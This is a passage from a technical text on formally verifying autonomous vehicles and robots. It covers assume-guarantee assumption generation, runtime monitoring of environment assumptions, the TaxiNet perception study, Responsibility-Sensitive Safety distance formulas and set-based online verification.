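An engineer who models the street before checking the car has to guess how loose to make the model. The engineer can start with the car instead. For a controller C, let W(C) again be everything the surroundings can do without making C violate its specification. If the engineer can compute W(C) and use it as the environment model, C automatically passes verification, and the remaining task is to check whether the real street stays within W(C). The car can do this as it drives, without a prediction of the street, provided its sensors measure the relevant quantities.

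### The weakest assumption

The method comes from assume-guarantee reasoning, which divides a proof between two components. Suppose S satisfies Φ whenever its environment obeys some assumption A, and suppose E does obey A. Then the two together satisfy Φ:

(A ∥ S ⊨ Φ) ∧ (E ⊨ A) ⇒ (S ∥ E ⊨ Φ)

Developers usually found A by trial and error, much as the SDV team developed its kernel model. *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, 2002) showed how to compute A instead.

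In their example, a component called Writer updates a shared variable. It first acquires a mutex, a lock that only one program can hold at a time, and releases it afterwards. The environment can also acquire and release the mutex, and it can use the variable with or without it. Φ requires that Writer and the environment never use the variable at the same time. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Combine Writer, the mutex and Φ into one model, with an error state that the model enters when Φ fails. Let the environment take any action at any time.
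2. Find the states from which Writer could reach the error through its own steps alone. No environment can prevent the error from there, so mark these states as errors too.
3. If a sequence of environment actions might or might not lead to an error, treat it as leading to one, because the environment cannot rely on luck.
4. Delete the error state and all transitions into it. The remaining state machine is A.

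If the environment uses the variable without holding the mutex, Writer can acquire the mutex and start using the variable too. Step 2 therefore marks the state as an error, and the resulting assumption is that the environment uses the variable only while it holds the mutex.

The algorithm can also find that no assumption is necessary, because the error is unreachable, or that none would help, because the initial state has become an error. In the remaining cases, A is the weakest assumption, meaning that an environment obeys A if and only if S satisfies Φ in that environment. A therefore never excludes an environment in which S would be safe.

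The three researchers tried this on control software for K9, an experimental Mars rover at NASA Ames. A developer suspected that one component might read a shared variable before another component had cleared it, but could not produce an execution that showed this. The algorithm derived a seven-state assumption from a model with 524 states. The assumption required the other component to acquire a mutex before reading the variable and to hold the mutex until it had cleared the variable. That component's design met this requirement, so the suspected error could not occur in the design.

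A weakest assumption may still be useless. For example, Giannakopoulou and colleagues note that a component might be safe only if its environment holds a lock forever. The assumption is also the weakest only for a given interface, because the algorithm needs a list of the environment's possible actions to compute which ones to forbid. On the rover, the environment was another program, and engineers could check its design against A. For environments that nobody can check in advance, Giannakopoulou and colleagues suggest using A as a runtime monitor.

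### Introspective environment modeling

Seshia developed this suggestion for autonomous systems and called it introspective environment modeling, because the analysis looks into the system to find out what the system needs from its surroundings. The problem is to find an assumption Ψ such that

S satisfies Ψ ⇒ Φ in every environment consistent with Σ

Ψ can refer to the system's internal state, sensor readings and actuator outputs, but not to the environment's own variables, because these may be unknown. The sensor model Σ is the set of all sequences of readings that the sensors could physically produce in some environment. Σ cannot map environment states to readings because the possible states are unknown.

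This problem has two useless solutions. The implication holds trivially if Ψ is never true, and it also holds if Ψ is Φ itself, but then the assumption is only that nothing will go wrong. Asking for the weakest assumption rules out a Ψ that is never true. To rule out Φ itself, Seshia requires that the environment violate Ψ well before it causes a violation of Φ, so that the system can switch to a more cautious mode with a weaker specification. The system must also be able to check Ψ while running, ideally in time and memory that do not grow with the length of the run.

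Φ is the weaker, sensor-based specification described earlier, so Seshia also requires that satisfying it guarantees the original property in every environment consistent with Σ. The 2019 paper gives no method for proving this guarantee, and a proof would require an accurate sensor model. Seshia expects realistic sensor models to be hard to build, but easier than environment models, because there are far fewer types of sensor than possible environments.

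### A car passing a slow lane

Seshia illustrates the idea with an autonomous car travelling at 20 m/s past a line of slower cars in the next lane, any of which might suddenly change lanes. A perfect lidar measures each one's position and velocity. The lanes are 3 metres wide and the cars at most 2 metres wide, so if every car is in the middle of its lane, a neighbour has to move at least 1 metre sideways to touch the autonomous car. The autonomous car drives straight and brakes if something moves into its path.

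The paper assumes a braking distance of 40 metres and derives a condition on the two nearest cars, A and B. A's sideways speed must be below 1 m/s and B's below 0.5 m/s. The other cars are beyond the braking distance, so they may do anything. The car rechecks the condition every few milliseconds.

These bounds depend on the paper's statement that the car stops in 2 seconds, which is the time it takes to cover 40 metres at a constant 20 m/s. A car that brakes evenly from 20 m/s to a halt averages 10 m/s, so it needs 4 seconds to cover that distance. After 2 seconds it has covered 30 metres and is still moving at 10 m/s. To stop in 2 seconds, it would need twice the deceleration and would stop within 20 metres, which is less than the shortest braking distance Seshia quotes for this speed.

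The paper does not give the positions of A and B, but its bounds correspond to cars 20 and 40 metres ahead. The table shows how the bounds change with position, ignoring the slow cars' forward movement:

| Distance to the other car | Time to reach it at 20 m/s | Sideways speed limit | Time to reach it while braking | Sideways speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.5 s | 2 m/s | 0.54 s | 1.87 m/s |
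| 20 m | 1 s | 1 m/s | 1.17 s | 0.85 m/s |
| 30 m | 1.5 s | 0.67 m/s | 2 s | 0.5 m/s |
| 40 m | 2 s | 0.5 m/s | 4 s | 0.25 m/s |

A's bound falls slightly, from 1 to 0.85 m/s, while B's falls by half, to 0.25 m/s. The specification also has to cover 4 seconds instead of 2, or it would omit the last 10 metres of the stop. Even the corrected figures cover only the time until the front of the car draws level with its neighbour, who could still hit the car's side.

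The condition is easy to check but gives too little warning. Suppose A, 20 metres ahead, swerves at 1.2 m/s. The monitor detects the violation immediately and the car brakes, but the car reaches A after 1.17 seconds at about 14 m/s. To gain time, the car would have to slow down before anyone swerved, or predict the swerve from an earlier sign.

### Cutting off the environment's winning moves

Seshia found the lane-change assumption by hand and called the process tedious. An algorithm already existed for simpler problems. Li, Sadigh and colleagues designed it for cars that drive themselves most of the time but sometimes hand control to a person (*Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, 2014). It guarantees a minimum warning time.

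The algorithm treats driving as a game between the controller and the environment. If some controller wins against every possible environment, no assumption is necessary. Otherwise, the environment has a winning strategy, and the algorithm looks for the least costly way to block it:

1. Draw a graph of the winning strategy. Each node is a situation, and each edge combines a move by the environment with a legal response by the controller.
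2. Mark the failures. These are nodes where the controller has no legal response left, and cycles in which the environment can prevent it from ever reaching a goal. Shrink each cycle to a single node.
3. Choose a warning time of T steps and remove every node less than T steps from a failure.
4. Give each remaining edge a cost and find the cheapest set of edges whose removal separates the starting nodes from the failures. This is the minimum-cut problem, for which fast algorithms exist.
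5. Turn each edge in the cut into a rule of the form "if the situation is now a, the environment does not do b next".

The assumption Ψ consists of all these rules. If the environment breaks one, the car alerts the driver at least T steps before a possible failure.

The cost of an edge reflects how often the alarm would be unnecessary and how long the driver would have to take over. Edges farther from a failure have a higher cost because the environment would need more hostile moves to cause one, so an alarm is less likely to be necessary and the driver would be in control for longer. For edges that do not lead directly to a failure, the cost is a penalty chosen by the designer, multiplied by the distance to the nearest failure and divided by the number of moves open to the environment. For ease of presentation, the researchers assume that these moves are equally likely.

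They applied the algorithm to a car, A, that has to follow another, B, without losing sight of it. A third car, C, can get in the way. The road has two lanes divided into squares, with even numbers in one lane and odd numbers in the other. A can see two squares ahead unless something blocks its view. In each step, A and C can move up to two squares forward and B can move one. With A in square 4, B in square 6, C in square 1 and a warning time of one step, the algorithm produced three rules. In the next step, none of the following may happen:

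- B moves to 8 and C moves to 5.
- B stays in 6 and C moves to 3.
- B stays in 6 and C moves to 5.

If B and C stay in their lanes, these rules forbid half of their six possible pairs of moves. The driver would therefore receive many warnings in traffic where C did not intend to cut in. With a longer warning time, the alarm would have to sound even further from any failure.

The proof that the warning comes in time assumes that every failure is at least T steps from the starting situation and that the calculated strategy is the environment's fastest way to win. Seshia also lists as limitations that the graph becomes too large for big problems, that the road has to be divided into squares, and that the sensor model is highly simplified.

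In *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy*, Torfah avoids the graph by treating the system as a black box, learning a monitor from its behaviour and refining the monitor with counterexamples. The monitor predicts from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to leave its operational design domain, here meaning the conditions in which its machine-learning components do not endanger safety. This can work for systems too complicated to model, but the monitor may be wrong in situations its training did not cover.

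### Drawing the boundary behind the camera

The interface in these examples lies between the car and the street, but it can also be placed inside the system, between the perception component and the controller that uses its estimates. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental system that steers a plane along a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet receives a camera image and estimates the plane's distance from the centre line and the angle of its heading. A controller uses these estimates to steer left, right or straight on. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

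Verifying this system directly would require a mathematical description of the camera, the network and everything that could affect an image. The team instead treated all of these as part of the environment. S consists only of the controller and a model of how the plane moves, and the network may return any estimate at any time. The estimates fall into a small number of ranges. The simplest version has three for distance and three for heading, so the network has nine possible outputs.

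The team first checked that S was safe with perfect estimates, then applied a modified version of the 2002 algorithm. If a command would take the plane into an error, the algorithm blocks the estimate that led to that command, because the network determines the estimates but cannot stop the plane from moving.

Suppose the plane is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, but the network wrongly estimates that it is too far left. The controller turns right, and in the model the plane moves into the right-hand range with its nose pointing right. Turning right again or going straight would now break a safety rule, so the next estimate must make the controller turn left. Three of the nine possible estimates do this, and the other six violate the assumption. Two of the three acceptable estimates are still wrong, one placing the plane near the centre line and the other having it point nearly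 straight.

The team repeated the analysis with finer divisions of the distance from the centre line:

| Distance ranges | Possible network outputs | States in S | States in the assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 15 | 45 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 s |
| 51 | 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 101 | 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 s |

In the simplest version, the assumption's seven states correspond to the seven combinations of distance and heading that the plane can safely reach, which is why the assumption stays so small. It tracks where the plane should be according to the model and checks whether each new estimate would lead to a safe command from there.

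The assumption in the table refers only to estimates, so a monitor can check it without knowing the plane's true position. Păsăreanu and colleagues also derived an assumption that refers to both estimates and true positions. A running system usually can't check this one, because it doesn't know its true position and relies on the network to estimate it. But developers can turn it into requirements for labelled test images, such as the three acceptable estimates above. The project's industrial partner was using these requirements to help specify what the network had to do.

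To gauge how often the monitor would raise an alarm, the team estimated the network's error rates from 11,108 images and calculated the probability that the network would violate the assumption at some point during a run. The probability tended to 1 as runs became longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. This is expected, because any repeated risk that does not shrink will eventually materialise. Even if the monitor raised an alarm only once in 10,000 estimates, at ten estimates a second it would do so every 17 minutes on average.

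The published error rates for one network are much worse than that. When the plane was pointing roughly straight ahead, the network reported a heading to the left 30% of the time. With these rates and the simplest version of the model, the chance of an alarm is about 8% by the second estimate. An alarm makes the monitor abort the run. A plane on a taxiway can stop, but other systems may need a more elaborate fallback controller.

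The new boundary removes part of the original difficulty. Rain, glare or an object nobody has thought of can affect the estimates in only nine ways, and the analysis covers all of them. But the surroundings can also affect the plane without going through the camera. In the model, a plane that starts on the centre line and never turns stays there. A broken network that always reported "on the centre line, pointing straight ahead" would therefore satisfy the assumption. If a crosswind pushed the real plane off the taxiway, the monitor would not raise an alarm.

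The monitor could also flag a working network as faulty. Suppose the wind pushes the plane to the right twice, and each time the network reports this correctly and the controller steers back. According to the model, the first correction has taken the plane left of the centre line, and the second would take it off the taxiway. The second correct estimate therefore sets off an alarm.

### Verifying decisions given beliefs

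Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, put the boundary in a similar place but prove a different kind of property. They consider systems in which a rational agent, a separate program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, makes the important decisions. Conventional control software handles details such as keeping an aircraft level. They aim to prove that the agent never chooses an action that it believes will lead to something bad.

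The model checker runs the agent's actual program with every possible combination of incoming information, so nobody has to model what the world is like. A robot searching for earthquake survivors, for example, must satisfy this property:

always (B can_leave → B found ∨ B area_empty)

B means "the agent believes". If the robot believes it can leave, it must believe either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. The robot may be wrong, because its sensors can miss a person under rubble. If we also assume that the sensors detect people accurately, then either the robot finds the person or the area really is empty.

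The researchers could not prove that a satellite stays on its path, since a broken fuel line might push it off. They proved instead that if the satellite believes it has left the path, it will form an intention to return. Failed proof attempts also exposed real programming errors. In one case, the satellite could receive an order to move to a new position while it was returning to its path, and would then try to go to both places at once.

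Fisher and colleagues give two reasons for accepting this weaker kind of guarantee. Nobody can model the real world precisely, so nobody can be certain what an action will do. People also judge one another in a similar way, by whether they decided competently with the information they had. Aircraft certification usually assumes that a pilot will try to fly safely, whereas an agent's program can be examined. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, say the approach helps answer whether an agent would decide as a human operator would, given the same sensor information.

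The comparison with a pilot is limited because a pilot who is wrong about the aircraft's position can often notice inconsistencies, whereas an agent does so only if its programmers have provided for it. The team also checked an agent for an unmanned aircraft against rules of the air, including the rule that an aircraft approaching another head-on must turn right. They proved that if the agent believes an object is approaching, it also believes that it is heading right. An aircraft with a jammed rudder and a faulty direction sensor could satisfy this property and still fly straight into the other aircraft.

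Wrong beliefs do not invalidate the proof, because it covers only the agent's decisions. The TaxiNet analysis goes further and establishes which wrong estimates will not take the plane off the taxiway, as long as the model of the plane's movement is accurate. Fisher and colleagues do not need such a model for their weaker result.

Verifying decisions can still find dangerous mistakes. In the Tempe crash, for example, it could have exposed the one-second delay before braking, because the software had already detected an emergency and was designed to wait before responding.

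### Checking the assumption during operation

Feeding an agent every combination of inputs takes a lot of computation, and some combinations may be unrealistic. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, tested a cruise-control agent with four inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is pressing the accelerator, and whether the driver is pressing the brake. With all combinations allowed, the verifier explored 949 states in about 19 minutes. When the team assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe, the verifier explored 355 states in less than 5 minutes.

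The assumption about the driver mattered more for a second version of the agent, which never overrides the driver. This version failed verification with unrestricted inputs, because a driver who keeps accelerating in unsafe conditions prevents the car from braking. It passed with the assumption. The researchers then ran it in a simple motorway simulator and caused a crash by accelerating when it was unsafe.

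Their runtime monitor, generated from the same description as the environment model, logged the violation when it happened. The log helps identify which assumption failed, but it does not provide the early warning Seshia demands. The longer paper, *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018), recommends running the monitor during testing, so that developers can correct the assumptions and verify the system again before anyone relies on it. After deployment, the system should hand control to a person or a failsafe system if a violation occurs.

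A monitor and the program it protects can also receive different information, because programs usually read their inputs through a library that may change the format. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2016) therefore adds a second proof, completed before deployment, that every alarm corresponds to a real violation of the assumption.

No such proof can help with a variable that does not affect the monitor's data. If a safe situation and a dangerous one produce the same data, the monitor must respond to both in the same way, so it either raises a false alarm in the safe situation or misses the danger in the other. The car whose sensors cannot detect a child behind a parked van has the same problem.

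For example, suppose the road in the lane-change scenario is so slippery that the car needs 80 metres to stop. The assumption places no limits on what cars between 40 and 80 metres ahead do, but they can now cause a collision. The lidar measures these cars' positions and speeds, but not how slippery the road is. If one of them pulls out sharply, the monitor will not report a violation, even though the car can no longer stop in time.

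However, a monitor can detect the effects of something its designers never considered. If the lane-change assumption applies to every object the lidar detects, a mattress sliding sideways off a lorry violates it just as a car would. The designers only need to have chosen measurements that reveal unexpected things early enough.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers specify, for each condition they monitor, the assumption, the signal and how often it is updated, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and who is responsible for confirming or resolving the event. In the lane-change example, a designer who wrote down the deadline would see that braking takes 4 seconds but the warning may come only 1.2 seconds before impact. The paper also recommends watching for gradual changes, such as more frequent interventions by a safety filter, because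 safety margins can shrink before any single event counts as a failure. Monitors can also fail because their information is outdated, their coverage is incomplete, or they raise so many alerts that people stop responding.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work extends these methods to more realistic perception and control, but somebody still has to supply the conditions it starts from. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) allows the surroundings to change during a run, for example from bright to dark. An expert lists a finite set of such conditions and provides a dataset for each, from which the method builds a probabilistic model of the perception network's errors. The method then analyses each condition over a short period and combines the results. This avoids a single huge analysis of the whole run, but the result doesn't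 cover any condition the expert left out.

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) also starts from a list of variables. The system under test may be a black box, such as a car on an obstructed track, and a simulation is used to determine whether it completed its task. The analyst divides the environment's variables into mandatory parameters and optional elements that enrich the scene, and looks for elements that are sufficient or necessary for a result. This could explain a failure without access to the car's software, but it cannot identify a cause that the simulated environment does not contain.

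*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) begins, like the TaxiNet study, with perfect perception. It assumes that an ideal observer h* and an ideal controller g* could keep the system inside a safe set of states R. In symbols, for every state x in R,

f(x, g*(h*(x))) ∈ R

where f describes how the system moves. This separates errors of perception from problems that even perfect perception could not solve, such as a car entering a bend too fast. The condition still depends on f, so a crosswind that f omits could push the system out of R even if the perception were perfect.

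Other researchers use a shield, a program that checks a controller's proposed actions and blocks the unsafe ones. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) requires that the shield's model allow every change that can occur in the environment, at least while the shield's other assumptions hold. The paper calls an environment that meets this requirement "compatible" and offers no safety guarantee for any other.

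*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) covers shields that have only uncertain estimates of the system's true state. It uses conformal prediction to replace a single estimate with a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The proof still assumes that the system starts in a safe state and that the shielded controller can never reach a "stuck" state, where the proof cannot give any lower limit on the safety of the next action.

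Li and colleagues explain in their survey of assumptions that the chosen probability in conformal prediction holds only if the data during operation follow the same distribution as the calibration data. Developers can test for a shift, but they need enough new data to recognise one, and the system may have left a single unusual street before they have collected it. The survey contrasts vague assumptions about sensing with one that is much easier to check, that at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. A monitor can detect when this assumption fails by keeping a short record of recent measurements, but it would not detect a sensor that delivers every measurement on time but gets them wrong.

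## Proofs that assume limits on how others behave

An engineer who cannot list everything other road users might do can still assume limits on their behaviour. Physics limits how hard a car can brake, traffic law forbids some manoeuvres, and a manufacturer can declare that its car drives only on certain roads. The engineer then proves that the car is safe as long as everyone stays within these limits. People choose these conditions themselves instead of computing them from the system, as the methods in the previous section do, so the proof's usefulness depends on how well they choose.

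### A formula for following distance

The best-known proposal is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) rules out a guarantee that a car will never be in an accident, because a boxed-in car cannot stop others from hitting it. RSS is instead meant to prove that the car never causes an accident.

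RSS takes its idea of blame from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Drivers already rely on assumptions about what others might reasonably do, and RSS turns some of these into formulas. The simplest covers a car following another in the same lane. The front car may brake suddenly, and the rear car must be able to stop in time. The smallest safe gap is

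d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time it may still be accelerating, at a rate of up to a. Afterwards it brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s and the rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, accelerates at up to 3 m/s² and then brakes at 4 m/s². In the worst case it covers 10.4 metres before braking and reaches 21.5 m/s, from which it needs another 57.8 metres to stop. If the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², it travels at least 25 metres before it stops. The rear car therefore needs a gap of about 43 metres. Other limits on the front car's braking give other gaps:

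| Hardest braking expected from the front car | Its stopping distance | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | 18 m |
| 6 m/s² | 33 m | 35 m |
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 43 m |
| 10 m/s² | 20 m | 48 m |
| Stops dead | 0 m | 68 m |

If the engineer assumes the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and it brakes at 10 m/s², the gap is 5 metres too short. In the worst case, the rear car hits the front car at about 6 m/s, or 23 km/h. The gap depends even more on the rear car's brakes. If the engineer could guarantee that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², a gap of 14 metres would be enough.

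The proof that the rear car never hits the front one uses induction over time. A situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. As soon as a situation becomes dangerous, the rear car must make a "proper response", which means accelerating no faster than a during the response time and then braking at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A collision can occur only in a dangerous situation. Every dangerous situation begins with a gap just large enough for the proper response to work, so it ends without a collision, and the same argument applies to the next one.

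A car can apply the rule to each of its neighbours separately and obey the strictest of the resulting limits on its acceleration. This method takes little computation, but it can fail if the rules change slightly. For example, if a car also had to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

The proof for two cars driving towards each other in one lane needs a stronger assumption. It requires the other driver to brake, whereas in the first case the front driver only had to avoid braking too hard. With both cars at 10 m/s, the same response time, and acceleration and braking of 4 m/s² on both sides, the formula for this case gives a gap of about 44 metres.

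### Who chooses the limits

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a rear car cannot know how hard the car in front can brake. Assuming a higher limit on the front car's braking is more likely to be correct, but it can keep the rear car so far back that it obstructs traffic. They argue that regulators should set these limits, since the limits determine what drivers may assume about one another.

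IEEE 2846 is a standard published in April 2022, whose working group includes car manufacturers, suppliers, universities and governments. It describes seven initial scenarios, including following another road user, meeting an oncoming one, and approaching a junction where something blocks the view (IEEE, 2022). For each scenario and type of road user, it lists the quantities that a safety model must put limits on, such as braking, sideways speed and response time. These limits are assumptions about "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, defined as behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

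The limits in the working group's overview are symbols, such as a maximum deceleration β_max, so someone still has to supply the numbers. The group found only two regulatory precedents at the time. A German rule allowed an automated car to assume that the vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s². A UN rule on automated lane-keeping classed any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

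Measurements of how people behave do not settle which values to assume either. The group's review of 30 documents includes a study of jaywalkers at junctions, whose average speed was 1.8 m/s and maximum 4.6 m/s. In the earlier calculation of a car passing a pedestrian one metre from its path, the car could travel at about 10 km/h if the average is used as the limit, but at less than 1 km/h if the maximum is used. Another entry in the review gives a maximum of 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of the fastest sprinters. IEEE's working group has since published guidance on choosing and validating values (IEEE 3321-2024) and completed an amendment to the standard. The standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction, and complying with it does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

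### Objections to the following-distance formula

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined the formula in a project supported by Intel, Mobileye's parent company. They note that most cars cannot brake harder than 1 g, or 9.8 m/s², which is close to the German limit. But better tyres or brakes can exceed it, and a car that hits a fallen boulder stops faster than any brakes could stop it. The rear car may also brake less hard than expected because its brakes are hot or wet, or because its tyres are on ice while the front car's are on cleared road.

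In the most extreme example given by Koopman and colleagues, a car drives down into an icy valley, far behind another car. The front car has already slid up the other side, and it slides back down and hits the car behind, which cannot stop either. A gap large enough for such conditions would be absurdly large on a dry summer road. They calculate that a car travelling at 25 m/s on ice would need to stay 727 metres behind a car that might stop instantly.

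They also found a mathematical flaw in the formula, which compares only where the two vehicles stop and so can miss a collision before then. Suppose a car at 30 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² approaches a lorry at 20 m/s that can brake at only 3 m/s². With a response time of 0.5 seconds and no acceleration, the formula gives a safe gap of 4.6 metres, because the lorry takes so long to stop. But if the lorry brakes, the gap shrinks by 5.4 metres before the car begins to brake, and the car actually needs a gap of about 19 metres to avoid a collision.

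This error cannot occur under the original proof's assumption that B is larger than b. It matters if an engineer tries to shorten the gap by relying on the front vehicle's weak brakes. Koopman and colleagues give a corrected formula, and *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* extends the calculation to other ways of controlling the rear car.

Mobileye has also responded to the complaint that safe gaps make a car drive too cautiously. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already suggested different values for wet roads, ice and snow. Their later paper, *Vision Zero* (2019), keeps the formal guarantee while allowing any braking profile, including one that begins early and gently. These replies address comfort and known road conditions, but neither helps a car that has not detected that it is on ice.

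### Predicting every legal movement

RSS reduces each encounter to a rule about distance. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich instead computes where every other road user could be over the next few seconds. The car may follow a planned path only if it can still reach safety whatever legal moves the others make.

A calculation in one dimension shows how such a prediction grows. Suppose another car is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 4 m/s². It might be anywhere between the following positions:

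| Time from now | Nearest position | Farthest position | Farthest position at a 14 m/s speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 6 m | 12 m | 12 m |
| 2 s | 6 m | 28 m | 26 m |
| 3 s | 6 m | 48 m | 40 m |

After three seconds the possible positions cover 42 metres of road, or 34 metres if the driver obeys the speed limit. On a real road the prediction also includes turns, lane changes and measurement errors. Most ordinary driving plans would fail a check against regions this large.

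Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, avoid this problem by verifying only the next part of the plan and adding an emergency manoeuvre to it. The procedure repeats as the car drives:

1. Any planner, including one based on machine learning, proposes a path. It may use the most likely behaviour of other road users.
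2. The verifier computes every region that others could legally occupy.
3. It finds the last moment on the proposed path from which the car can still escape.
4. From that moment it plans a fail-safe manoeuvre that avoids all the regions and ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.
5. If both parts pass, the car may start on the new path. Otherwise it keeps to the manoeuvre it verified in the previous round.

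The argument is again inductive. If the car starts with a verified escape manoeuvre and replaces it only with another verified one, it always has an escape. It rarely has to use the manoeuvre, because a new plan usually passes verification before the last moment at which the escape must begin. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018) describe a trade-off in the choice of manoeuvre in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*. Gentle braking is more comfortable but takes longer, so the verifier has to predict further ahead. The predicted regions then grow, and the verifier rejects more plans.

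Pek and Althoff criticise RSS because other road users may not follow the common-sense rules it assumes. Their own method assumes that others obey traffic law, although it can adjust its predictions for individual road users who misbehave. They see a legal advantage in this assumption, because after a collision they could prove that someone else had broken a rule. Such a proof could help the manufacturer, but it would not protect a child who ran into the road.

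### The evaluation in Munich

*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) reports 127 runs with a BMW 7 Series. In some runs, the planner proposing the path chose speeds at random and ignored an obstacle ahead. The verifier let the car continue until the last safe moment, then made it brake or swerve.

In another test, a simulated vehicle cut in front of the test car and braked hard. The test car made an emergency stop when it could use only the two leftmost lanes, but swerved onto the shoulder when it could use that too, because swerving could begin slightly later than braking. The sharpest manoeuvre, around a foam pedestrian whose movements were simulated, reached a sideways acceleration of 4.8 m/s².

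Such tests were too dangerous to run among several real road users, so Pek recorded traffic in Munich and applied the verifier to three difficult scenes: a left turn, a lane change and jaywalking pedestrians. In the left turn, the car had to give way to oncoming vehicles and a cyclist. Between 2.4 and 5.4 seconds into the scene, the verifier could not rule out a collision, so the emergency manoeuvre was to stop before the junction. Once the cyclist had passed, the verifier approved the turn, and the car completed it ahead of the oncoming traffic. The car could go first partly because the law forbade one oncoming car from turning right into the space behind it without keeping a safe distance.

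According to Pek, the car followed only safe paths in all scenarios, and tests with recorded traffic showed that it was not overly cautious. These results are good evidence that the calculations run fast enough and that a real car can carry out the manoeuvres, but weaker evidence about city driving, because people in a recording cannot react to the car.

The method also assumes that the car detects obstacles as soon as they come into view and receives correct information about their type. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software often classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, so a prediction of legal vehicle movements might not have included her path across the road.

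The approach suits planners that nobody can verify directly. *SanDRA* (2025) uses it to check driving decisions made by a large language model. The guarantee holds as long as other road users follow the assumed traffic rules, and it does not depend on how the model reached its decision.

### Proofs about programs and physics together

Set-based prediction repeats its analysis throughout the journey, but André Platzer's group at Carnegie Mellon University does most of its analysis beforehand, by proving theorems about hybrid systems. In these systems, a program makes decisions at intervals while the physical world changes continuously. The model is a short program that mixes ordinary instructions with differential equations. It can leave a choice open, such as any acceleration between two limits, and the proof then covers every value. KeYmaera X, the group's theorem prover, checks the proof.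 No algorithm can find every such proof, so a person usually has to help.

In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer give the example of a car approaching a stationary obstacle. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and chooses every 0.5 seconds between accelerating at 3 m/s² and braking at 5 m/s². Wind and slope can change either rate by up to 1 m/s². Braking is therefore at least 4 m/s², which stops the car within 50 metres. If the car instead accelerates until the next decision, it may travel 10.5 metres and reach 22 m/s, and then need another 60.5 metres to stop. The controller may therefore accelerate only if the obstacle is more than 71 metres away, and otherwise it must brake.

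To prove this safe for a journey of any length, the engineer looks for a condition that stays true after every round. Here, the condition is that the obstacle is farther away than the car's current stopping distance. It stays true when the car accelerates because of the 71-metre rule, and when the car brakes because the stopping distance shrinks at least as fast as the gap.

The ground-robot proof that Luckcuck and colleagues describe extends this reasoning to moving obstacles. As in the earlier pedestrian calculation, the robot only has to be standing still when contact occurs, and the proof needs an upper limit on the obstacles' speed.

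Suppose a robot travels at 1 m/s, accelerates or brakes at 1 m/s², and decides every 0.1 seconds. In the worst case it accelerates for one more 0.1-second interval before braking, and travels 0.71 metres in 1.2 seconds before it stops. A person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 1.8 metres in that time. The robot can approach to within 0.71 metres of a wall before braking, but it must start to brake when the person is 2.5 metres away.

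The proof covers any route the person takes within the speed limit, so it doesn't depend on predicting the route. It would not cover someone running faster than that limit, and the robot needs a rough estimate of the person's position.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used KeYmaera X to check the RSS rules for cars in the same lane. When the cars travel in the same direction, the rear car's stopping point must stay behind the front car's. The theorem covers every controller that follows the rules, so a manufacturer can choose one for comfort and show that it never does anything the general model forbids. They also used a verified method to translate such controllers into Python for simulations.

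### Collision advice for aircraft

Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues applied the same kind of proof to ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration. ACAS X tells pilots to climb, descend or avoid certain vertical speeds. Its advice comes from a large table that its developers computed in advance by optimisation, so nobody can check its safety by reading a few rules.

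The researchers modelled the two aircraft and derived the positions and speeds from which each piece of advice would prevent a near collision, rather than verifying the table directly. They defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

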